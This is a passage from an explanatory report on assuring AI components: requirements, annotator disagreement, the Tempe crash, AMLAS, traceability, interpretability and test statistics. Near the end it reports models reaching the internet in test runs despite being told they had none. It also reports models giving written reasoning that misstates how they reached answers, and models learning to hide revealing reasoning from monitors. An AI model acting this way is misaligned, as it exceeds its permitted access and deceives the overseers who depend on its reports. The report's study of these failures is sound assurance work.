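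The same analysis applies to the earlier examples. At Warsaw the A320's software followed its rule, but the rule did not capture what "on the ground" was supposed to mean. For the blurred X-rays, the requirement to flag cracks was reasonable, and the mistake was to assume that the plant's images would resemble the test images.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its requirements under stated assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that for systems in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify the other two relations. People can often recognise bad behaviour but cannot state the rule in advance. For example, someone may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. Engineers could train a predictor on people's past judgements instead of writing rules, but it could match every recorded judgement and still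 differ from people on new cases. The weld component is such a predictor, trained on inspectors' past judgements.

Certification is possible when a system's intended behavior and its operating environment are both strictly limited. The paper's example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and arithmetic determines the correct answer for each. But certifying that the circuit adds correctly does not show whether it will overheat.

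The relations are hard to separate in a trained component. The labels in an image collection stand in for the requirement, and the selection of images stands in for the model of the world. If the developers set aside part of the same collection for testing, the test relies on the same labels and selection. A component can then score perfectly against a wrong standard, and the score will appear in the assurance case as evidence that the component is fit for use.

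### When the experts disagree

Suppose two experienced inspectors label the same set of test images. The first marks 1,000 images as cracked. The second marks 980 of those as cracked and all the rest as sound, so they disagree about 20, or 2 per cent of the 1,000. The component flags the 980 undisputed cracks and passes the other 20. It has missed no cracks by the second inspector's labels, but 20 in 1,000 by the first's, which is 20 times the manufacturer's target of 1 in 1,000. The labels are not consistent enough to show whether the component meets that target. Testing ten times as many images would not help, since the inspectors would then disagree about 200 or so.

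The problem would be worse if the inspectors disagreed on 2 per cent of all the plant's X-ray images. They would then disagree on 4,000 of the 200,000 images taken each year, four times the number of cracked welds.

A test report may not show that annotators disagreed about the labels. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) notes that developers most often settle disagreements by majority vote, and that the final data often keeps a single label however much disagreement there was. Yet *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) found that the performance of classification algorithms followed different trends depending on whose labels, or which combination of labels, were used as the ground truth.

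The same person may also label the same item differently on different occasions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81 per cent of their second labels matched the first. Trained X-ray inspectors may do far better, but they would have to be almost perfectly consistent to test a target of 1 in 1,000.

Whether a weld is cracked is a matter of fact, and the manufacturer could settle it for the 20 disputed welds by cutting them open, though this would destroy the pipes. It would still have to decide how deep a crack must be before it matters, which depends on what the pipe will carry and how much risk its owner accepts. Many other tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fair, have no equivalent physical test.

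A cheaper rule is to count an image as cracked if any inspector says so. The component in the example would then fail its test. The manufacturer could lower the threshold until the component also flagged the disputed welds, and pay for the extra inspections. Alternatively, it could report the disagreement along with the result. In the 2013 study, measured performance was lowest when a mark from any one annotator counted and highest when only marks with broad agreement counted, so reporting both figures gives a range. For the weld component, the range is 0 to 20 misses in 1,000. *STABLEVAL* (2026) recommends modelling the annotators' uncertainty instead of forcing their judgements into single labels, and describes a method that also estimates how strict each annotator is. These methods don't make the standard more precise, but they stop the manufacturer from claiming more precision than its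 labels support.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

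The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, it classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. It tracked her until the collision, but never correctly predicted her path or slowed. She was about 115 metres from the nearest pedestrian crossing. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and a longer quotation in Streetsblog (2019) links the absence of a crossing to the system's failure to recognise where she was going.

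Uber's stated operating conditions limited self-driving to designated routes that the company had mapped in advance, including this road. But designating a route does not specify what the car will meet on it. Brick paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath, and there were four signs against crossing, which suggests that the city expected some people to try. In a one-day count that June, made at the NTSB's request, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 150 metres of the road, although a nearby event had probably raised the number. A tester working only from the design would have had no reason to stage a crossing there.

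A second design decision concerned braking. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the woman within the limits set for its brakes. The design did not allow emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to take over. The system was therefore following its specification when it did not brake hard. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and her phone was streaming a television show. The requirements were only one factor, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators, its safety culture and Arizona's lack of a safety-focused approval process.

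### General-purpose models

The requirement for the weld component at least specifies one task and one kind of input. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text, and users choose the task after the developer has released the model, so nobody can list the kinds of question they will ask, let alone the correct answers.

Developers try to fill this gap with specifications, which are written principles for how a model should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of such specifications using twelve leading models and more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between competing values. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, wording open to several interpretations, and too little detail to separate better answers from worse ones. In the scenarios where the models disagreed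 most, violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as frequent. Disagreement between models can therefore help developers find weak passages, much as disagreement between inspectors helps identify images where the meaning of "cracked" is unclear.

Suppose the pipe manufacturer asks a language model to summarise a month of weld records on one page. A principle of brevity favours leaving out a borderline weld, but a principle of not withholding safety information favours including it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that when the developer's document does not rank such principles, the people who rate the model's answers and the algorithms that train it have a great deal of discretion in settling the conflict. Here too, the training data completes the specification, and the developer may never have made the choice deliberately.

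If training data is the specification, buyers are in a worse position than developers because they often cannot read most of it. Adelard notes that most commercial uses of machine learning start from a model that someone else has trained, which the buyer then trains further on its own data. In many cases, there is no reliable record of the original training data.

Requirements are also harder to write for models that act on the world, because they must cover what to do when an assumption turns out to be false. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models had reached the internet in 3 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, although they had been told they had no internet access. Nothing required the models to stop or ask for help when their surroundings contradicted their instructions, and few people would think to give a human tester that instruction. Krentsel and colleagues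 attribute the break-ins partly to this missing requirement.

### Writing better requirements

An AI component will make mistakes on some inputs, so it will fail any requirement written in absolute terms. Adelard recommends stating the range of inputs on which the component has to work and the acceptable level of performance on them. That level can vary with the type of error. For a component that looks for structural defects in images, a developer might require better performance on large defects than on small ones, and tolerate false alarms more readily than misses.

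The University of York's method for the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) turns this advice into a procedure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it on a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They begin with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this figure by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing one. They then convert that chance into a requirement for the detector, allowing for the many frames the camera takes of each sign and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. Other requirements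 limit false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

AMLAS then translates these into at least two kinds of requirement for the trained model. A performance requirement sets a minimum score, here 0.90 on a standard measure that combines how many signs the detector finds, how often its detections are right and how accurately it places them. A robustness requirement lists conditions under which the model must still reach that score. For stop signs, these include levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged.

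Even requirements written with this much care can be ambiguous. The figure of 95 per cent could apply to the frames of each sign separately or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames together, a detector could pass while missing 1 sign in 20 completely, as long as it recognised the others in every frame. A car with this detector would drive through some junctions without stopping. The developers also have to show that a score of 0.90 is enough to satisfy the original requirements, because the score combines errors with very different consequences.

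Because the data serves as much of the specification, AMLAS also sets requirements for it. The data must be relevant to where the system will be used, accurately labelled, and balanced between the classes, and it must cover all the listed conditions. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so the developers would have to remove signs that do not occur in Britain. They also had too few images of heavy rain, so they added artificial ones.

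These requirements can conflict. If the weld images matched the plant's output, only 1 in 200 would show a crack, so the dataset would be far from balanced. Adelard accepts that developers may include more of the dangerous cases than occur in service, although this makes the data less like the real world. Completeness is also hard to achieve. The levels listed for stop signs give 1,728 combinations, and the example requires images of every combination that can occur.

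AMLAS has limits that its developers acknowledge. Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how to assure a complete description of the operating conditions, and that the method is mainly intended for conventional machine learning rather than large language models. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (a co-creator of AMLAS) note that it gives no detailed techniques for writing the requirements. They favour partial specifications, which state firmly what can be stated, with monitoring in service to cover some of the rest. Adelard doubts that anyone can show that data requirements are enough to produce the intended behaviour, because nobody understands well enough how the data shapes the trained model. This lack of understanding makes it hard to trace a requirement into the implementation.

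A causal model of the environment can help to decide which conditions belong on the list. The manufacturer would write down what can make an image misleading. A heavy press near the X-ray machine might shake it and blur the image, thick steel might reduce the contrast, and a crack at an awkward angle to the beam might leave hardly any trace. The collection ought to contain images that show the effect of each cause. With such a model, the manufacturer could have predicted blurred images before seeing one, just by noticing the press. But the model would include only the causes that somebody had thought of. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about any formal description of the world, since adding detail doesn't show that nothing important has been left out.

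They also suggest asking reviewers to find ways to meet the requirements while defeating their purpose. A reviewer of the weld component might notice that if a rare type of crack accounts for 1 crack in 2,000, the component could miss every crack of that type and still meet the target of 1 miss in 1,000. If that type is also the most likely to burst a pipe, meeting the target would not protect the people it was written for. The manufacturer could then set a separate target for that type, provided it can find enough examples for testing.

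## Reduced traceability

Suppose the manufacturer does set a separate target for the rare type of crack. If the component were conventional software, a reviewer could find the lines of code that detect such cracks, read them, and check that some test runs them. But the component's behaviour comes from several million learned numbers, and nobody can say which of them it uses to detect rare cracks. The component is therefore less traceable, although the reviewer can still find out which images were used in training and which version is running at the plant.

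### Four kinds of trace

The word "traceability" covers at least four links.

| Trace | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to implementation | Reviewers can point to the code that meets each requirement, and to the reason for each piece of code | Lost: nobody can say which learned numbers meet a requirement |
| Test to implementation | Tools record which statements and decisions each test ran | Lost in practice: every test uses almost the whole network |
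| Output to cause | Engineers can replay an input and step through the program to the line responsible | Mostly lost: engineers can replay the calculation, but its steps have no readable meaning |
| Model to the data and settings that produced it | Version records identify the source code and the tools that built the program | Developers can keep this link if they record data, labels and settings from the start |

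Neural networks lose the link from requirements to implementation because people cannot interpret their weights (the learned numbers), according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers. Adelard notes that without this link, engineers cannot carry out many of the checks that normally give confidence in a design and its implementation.

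These losses affect only the trained network, and the conventional software around it keeps all four links. Engineers can also analyse the code that runs the network's calculation, for example to prove that it will never stop with a run-time error, but that proof would not show whether the component finds cracks.

Traceability is imperfect in conventional projects too. *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola et al., 2025) describes tracing by hand as laborious and error-prone. AI tools can propose links between requirements and code, but a tool might link a requirement for data encryption to unrelated logging functions, and the mistake could go unnoticed if people have stopped checking. A reviewer who finds a wrong link in conventional software can look for the right one, but a neural network may have no identifiable part that corresponds to the requirement.

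### What structural coverage does for aviation software

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, developers must trace every function to its requirements and tests. They must also measure structural coverage, or how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. The tests for Levels A, B and C described earlier differ in how finely they measure it.

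Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, then run them while a tool records which parts of the code ran. If no test reached some part, engineers have to find out why. The testers may have overlooked a requirement, or the code may do something useful that nobody wrote down. The code may also be a leftover with no purpose, or belong to an option that this aircraft does not use.

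If a programmer working on the A320's braking logic had left in a line that raises the spoilers whenever a maintenance switch is on, and no requirement mentioned the switch, no test would set it. A structural coverage tool would report that the line never ran, and somebody would have to justify the line or delete it. Structural coverage is therefore one of the few practical ways to look for hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions, which is the subject of the fourth of the "4+1" principles. However, it cannot reveal missing code.

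### Why coverage fails for a neural network

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing negative values with zero. A short loop of code does this for every neuron, and any image runs the whole loop. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent structural coverage.

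The same test would also reach 100 per cent code coverage if the weights were random, or if the developers had trained the network to recognise cats, because the code would be the same. Code coverage therefore does not measure what the component has learned. Engineers normally use it to find unexecuted lines to investigate, but here there are none.

Pei, Cao and colleagues tried to make test coverage meaningful for neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017) by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Their "neuron coverage" is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. One image activates only some of the neurons, so coverage starts low and increases as the tests become more varied.

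Later research cast doubt on neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test inputs designed to increase it. Test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and were more strongly biased towards particular answers. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues suggested that earlier successes came from searching for deliberately deceptive inputs, and that coverage itself contributed little.

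A likely reason is that nobody designed the individual neurons. A programmer writes a line for a purpose, so a test that skips the line leaves that purpose unchecked. Neurons get their roles, often several each, from training, and the output depends on combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron in the weld component responds to dark lines and another to grainy images, and the component goes wrong only when both respond strongly. One test with a dark line and another with a grainy image would cover both neurons but miss the error.

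### Repairing a missed crack

Suppose a customer finds a cracked weld that an AI inspection component had passed. If the component were conventional software, an engineer would replay the image, find the faulty line of code, correct it, and use the traces to list the requirements and tests that the correction affects. With the AI component, the engineer can replay the image and get the same wrong result, but there is no faulty line to correct. Adelard considers even the idea of a fault in an AI component debatable, and uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent.

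The developers notice that the crack ran along the edge of the weld. They guess that the training data contained too few cracks of this kind, add 300 more images of such cracks, and retrain the component. The new version flags the weld. But retraining has adjusted weights throughout the network, so the scores of other images have also changed. Adelard warns that such changes are likely to introduce additional errors, and that predicting their effects is currently feasible only for the simplest models.

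Suppose the old version of a component missed 8 of 10,000 test images of cracked welds. The new version also misses 8, including 5 that the old version caught. If those 5 show deep cracks and the 5 it now catches show shallow ones, the repair has made the component more dangerous without changing its miss rate. The developers can keep the test images, the labels and much of the argument about operating conditions, but they need new test results.

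In conventional iterative development, each round typically adds a function and leaves most of the system unchanged. Engineers test the new function and rerun existing tests to check that nothing else has broken. For an AI component, Adelard expects developers to repeat all the testing after each change, and usually all the training. Some tests are quick to repeat, since a computer can retest the component on 10,000 stored images in minutes. But repeating a three-month trial alongside human inspectors takes another three months. The same problem arises with any update after approval.

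Repeated repairs also make a test less trustworthy. Suppose a version passes if it misses no more than 10 of the 10,000 images, and every version the developers produce would miss 12 in 10,000 on average. Each version has about a 35 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88.

Adelard describes this danger as overfitting to the test cases. Testing the final version on fresh images would avoid it, but the plant produces only about 1,000 cracked welds a year, so it would need ten years to collect another 10,000.

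Two other repairs would preserve more of the evidence. The manufacturer could lower the threshold, which cannot increase the number of misses, so the old result of 8 in 10,000 would remain an upper limit for that test. Or it could add a rule to the conventional software that sends every image of the affected type of pipe to an inspector, and reviewers could read and trace that rule. The manufacturer can predict what either repair will do, though neither improves the network.

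### Why a good process counts for less

In conventional software, evidence of a good development process is valuable partly because each phase removes faults that earlier phases introduced. Suppose a project starts with 100 faults, and a design review, a code review and the final tests each catch 60 per cent of the faults that reach them. The number falls to 40, then 16, then about 6.

Suppose that 100 systematic labelling mistakes enter the weld project. A second inspector checks the labels and catches 60 of them. The other 40 go into training, which turns them into small changes spread over millions of weights. Nobody can find the mistakes by reviewing the weights, so only the final tests can catch them. If the tests also catch 60 per cent, 16 mistakes remain, instead of the 6 that would remain if a review of the weights could catch 60 per cent first. The true figure could be higher, because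 test labels made by the same inspectors may contain the same mistakes.

Another of Adelard's doubts about process evidence is that good practice is hard to identify, because AI development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm, the data and the resources available. Written accounts of good practice may also go out of date very soon.

Reduced traceability also weakens independent confidence building, the second leg of UK nuclear practice. Adelard notes that independent assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Both legs then depend heavily on testing, so they may miss the same mistakes.

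Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar concern at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which thinks the draft aviation standard for machine learning focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to provide evidence for each. This is a reasonable response to weak process evidence, but it makes the assurance case depend even more on the quality of the tests.

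Testing cannot fully replace process evidence. For example, if someone accidentally includes the test images in the training data, the component will do very well on them, and the results will not reveal the mistake. Only controls on how people handle the images can prevent or detect it.

### Keeping records

Developers can preserve the link from a model to its data and settings more fully than any other link. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects them to document every step from data collection through training to the deployed model. For the weld component, the records would include the images, the labels and who made them, the training program, its settings, the random numbers from which training started, and the final weights.

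With such records, developers investigating the missed crack can count the edge cracks in the training data and check whether an inspector had labelled similar welds "sound". They can also correct suspect labels, train again and see whether the score rises. But one experiment proves little, because retraining changes other things too. A more convincing test would be to train several versions with the old labels and several with the corrected ones, from different random starting points, and compare the two groups.

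The records also have to cover the model's transfer to the machine that runs it. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and may then convert it for a smaller one, which can introduce subtle differences. If the plant's computer stores the weights with fewer digits, a weld that scored 0.502 in the laboratory might score 0.499, fall below the 0.5 threshold and ship. EASA's guidance requires developers to document such conversions and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can check this only after integrating the model into the wider system or its software.

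### Tying evidence to a version

Even careful developers may leave an old test result in an assurance case after the model has changed. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to prevent this. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record with six fields: the property tested, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence, and the context in which the result holds. The evidence field contains a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code calculated from the model file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different hash. After retraining, the record of 8 misses in 10,000 would no longer match the weld component, and an automatic check could block the new version until someone had tested it.

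The framework also has rules for deriving new records from old ones. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The system calculates a new accuracy without rechecking the documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

For a collection of documents, this calculation is correct if both figures are right. It would not give the accuracy of a model trained on the documents. Zhao recognizes a similar difference elsewhere, in that a record showing that a dataset contains no personal information does not guarantee the privacy of a model trained on it. Developers have to measure how well the model resists attacks that try to extract information about its training data.

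Some of the rules need more caution. When two models vote, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the attacks that defeat one model never defeat the other, both answer correctly in only 40 per cent of cases and disagree in the other 60 per cent. The estimate of 0.6 may therefore not be conservative, depending on how the system settles a split vote.

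Zhao demonstrates the framework on one illustrative chatbot and acknowledges that it works best for evidence that is quantifiable and certain. For more subjective matters, Zhao proposes that an expert sign a review and that the automatic check require this signed review. The framework could not have prevented the problem with blurred X-rays, because a record of the test on sharp images would have had the right hash, the right format and an excellent score.

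### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA has developed a broader replacement called learning assurance, the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, cope with new inputs and be robust. EASA adds a second V to the traditional V-model to cover data management, training and checking the trained model. Engineers call the combined model a W.

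In effect, learning assurance replaces the lost link with an indirect one through the data. A requirement to find edge cracks becomes a requirement for training images of edge cracks and for separate test images of them. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the data and the test results without understanding the weights. But the reviewer cannot trace how training turned those images into behaviour, and so cannot tell whether the component will find an edge crack unlike any in the collection.

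In its guidance, EASA addresses this by asking for "quantifiable generalization bounds", numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. Theory can supply such bounds, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project on this and related problems. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the final report, the project identified and assessed "some methods and tools".

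Regulators have so far limited what they will accept. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially consider only components trained by supervised learning before use, and none that require Level A or B. In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network performs a Level D function, below the three levels described earlier, and the pilot always makes the decision. It replaces a slower algorithm, so its developers presumably had something to compare it with, as the developers of the ACAS Xu networks did.

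The joint standard that would make learning assurance common practice, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. EUROCAE, the European standards body, opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first version to cover only Levels C and D.

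EASA's guidance is also still changing. EASA (2026) invited comments on a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to systems that operate with no human present. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

### Looking inside the network

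None of these replacements explains why the component missed a particular crack. *Identifying machine learning deviations*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, tells developers to identify what might make a machine-learning component depart from its required behaviour, but the entry had only "To be determined" under "practical guidance".

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. For image components, they commonly use a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that seem to have influenced the score most. A heatmap of the missed weld might highlight a lead marker beside the weld instead of the crack. But heatmaps can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still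 produced much the same maps. The developers of the weld component could check the heatmap by covering the marker and seeing whether the score changes.

Researchers have made progress in tracing the internal steps of language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the activity helped cause the answer. However, their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it explains one output at a time, so it cannot show that a model meets a requirement across all its inputs.

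Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can more easily interpret. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these pieces to detect harmful intent in users' requests. This worked less well than applying a simple classifier directly to the network's internal values. The pieces seem to have left out some information the task needed.

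Another approach is to build networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could isolate the small part of the network responsible. This approach comes closest to restoring the link between requirement and implementation, but at a given size, models that were easier to interpret were less capable. The researchers also had difficulty keeping larger models interpretable.

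### Is written reasoning a trace?

An assessor can use a log from conventional software to trace an output to its cause because a programmer placed the logging instruction at the point in the code where the event occurs. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the same network generates both the reasoning and the answer. Nothing in the network's construction guarantees that the written reasoning describes the calculation behind the answer.

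To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers have added a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model chooses C with the hint and another answer without it, the hint influenced the result. Yet models often leave the hint out of their written reasoning and justify the answer on other grounds. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. The model they studied added 36 and 59 along separate paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

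A model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard for it to solve without writing down intermediate results, because the later steps then depend on the text. Researchers can confirm this dependence by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. In several experiments, people or programs that read the reasoning detected more misbehaviour than those that saw only the model's actions. But when developers penalise a model during training for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, it may learn to leave out the revealing text and continue misbehaving.

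An assessor should therefore take an incriminating passage in a model's reasoning seriously, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the pipe manufacturer's language model leaves a borderline weld out of the monthly summary and gives the reason that the crack was too shallow to report. The assessor can reorder the same records and run the model several times with each order. If the weld regularly appears in the summary when it is near the top of the list, the depth of the crack was not the whole reason for leaving it out.

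## Complexity and the limits of testing

An assessor who cannot tell from the weights why a component missed a crack can still run it on images and count its mistakes. Tests therefore have to provide much of the confidence that assessors of conventional software get from reading the design. How much confidence tests can provide depends on how complex the task, the model and the environment are.

### Task, model and environment

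*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts and their interactions alone. It separates problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by the machine-learning technique, because engineers have to deal with them differently.

A task is complex if the line between right and wrong answers is intricate. A model is complex if many parts interact to produce each answer. An environment is complex if many circumstances can affect the input, including some that nobody has listed.

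Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, compare a software thermostat with one that uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. Both do the same simple task, but the software version is much more complex. For harder tasks, they argue, replacing software with hardware usually solves nothing, because the complexity comes from what people want the system to do.

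The weld component works in a fairly simple environment, with one kind of machine in one building, but its task is harder and its model has several million learned numbers. A self-driving car has the most complex environment of the systems discussed so far. Rueß and Burton note that it shares the road with human drivers and with automated cars from other manufacturers that follow different norms, so traffic can behave in ways that no single manufacturer controls.

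The manufacturer could simplify the environment by shielding the X-ray machine from vibration, or simplify the task by using the component on only one grade of steel. It could also replace the network with a small decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can read. But the tree might miss 5 cracks in 1,000 where the network misses 1. Replacing the network would then lower the assurance risk but raise the output risk.

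### When complexity is excessive

A system is too complex to assure when the available analysis cannot cover it. The number of possible inputs alone does not determine this. The five collision-avoidance tables described earlier cover about 450 million situations, and a computer can check a network against all of them. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, far too many to test, but a reviewer can follow the rule for carrying digits and see that it works for every pair.

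Neither method works for the weld component. The number of possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in 256 shades of grey has about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle, so a tester might instead describe each weld by 20 features, such as the crack's length and angle and the thickness of the steel. With ten levels for each feature, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about 3 million years. Reviewers cannot shorten the work by reasoning about groups of images, because they do not know which images the network treats alike.

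A better method of analysis could make it possible to assure the same component without changing it. Until then, the manufacturer can test only a tiny sample of the possible images and has to infer from that sample how the component will behave on the rest.

### Behaviour between two tests

Testers of conventional software face the same problem and often solve it by testing near boundaries. The A320's rule compared the aircraft's altitude with 10 feet. If the program gives the right answer at 9 and 11 feet, a tester who has read the code can be confident about 5 feet, because the program does nothing with the altitude except compare it with 10.

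Adelard gives two reasons why boundary testing can fail for AI. Testers may be unable to identify the boundaries because the requirements are vague or exist only as examples. Behaviour between the boundaries may also be unpredictable, and researchers have observed defects far from any expected boundary. The weld component might flag cracks 2 and 4 millimetres long but miss one of 3 millimetres because its end lines up with a scratch. Rueß and Burton mention attacks that fool a deep neural network by altering a single pixel.

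Conventional software can behave erratically too. A bridge that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can assume such continuity when validating software. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and testers may have no measure of stress they can increase to create a safety margin. Still, they can usually work out where a conventional program's behaviour can change by reading its code, which they cannot do by reading a trained network's weights.

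The manufacturer might look for the component's weak spots by treating a score near the threshold as a sign of uncertainty. Some models also output a separate confidence figure. Adelard advises operators not to rely on such figures, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the probability of a correct answer.

### How many tests without a miss?

If testers cannot infer the result for one image from the result for another, they can use statistics. Nobody can describe which images make the component fail, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat its failures as if they were random, even though the component gives the same image the same score every time.

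Let p be the probability that the component misses a crack on any one demand. It catches the crack with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it catches all of n cracks with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The testers want a test that a component at the limit of the target would rarely pass. They choose a small probability α, such as 0.05, and require

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

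n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For the weld component's target, p is 0.001. With α at 0.05, which engineers call 95 per cent confidence, n is 2,995. For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01. The last column of the table shows how long the plant, at 1,000 cracked welds a year, would take to supply enough demands for the 95 per cent test.

| Target | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Years of the plant's cracks (95%) |
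|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.3 |
| 1 miss in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 |
| 1 miss in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30 |

For small p, the formula gives about 3/p at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives these rounded versions and extends them to software that runs continuously by counting hours instead of demands. To support a claim of at most 10⁻⁹ failures an hour with 99 per cent confidence, testers need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years for a single unit.

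"95 per cent confidence" means that a component that misses exactly 1 crack in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that a component that passes is good also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test.

Requiring zero misses also rejects many good components. A component that misses 1 crack in 2,000, half the target rate, passes all 2,995 tests only 22 per cent of the time. Even one that misses 1 in 10,000 fails about 26 per cent of the time. If the testers allow a single miss and raise the number of tests to about 4,740, the chance of rejecting the 1-in-10,000 component falls to about 8 per cent. They have to choose the allowance before testing begins, because adding tests only after seeing a miss gives a bad component a second chance to pass and lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

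### What the formula assumes

Calculating a safety integrity level from a product's operating history is quick, but most of the difficulty lies in showing that the calculation applies. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because assessors kept meeting developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and claim a level. They say this generally fails because the conditions for using the mathematics do not hold.

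The demands have to be independent. If the testers X-ray each of 300 cracked welds ten times, they have 3,000 images but far fewer independent demands. In the worst case, where the ten images of a weld always give the same result, the test supports a target of about 1 miss in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Software that remembers earlier inputs also needs special treatment, because one demand can affect the next.

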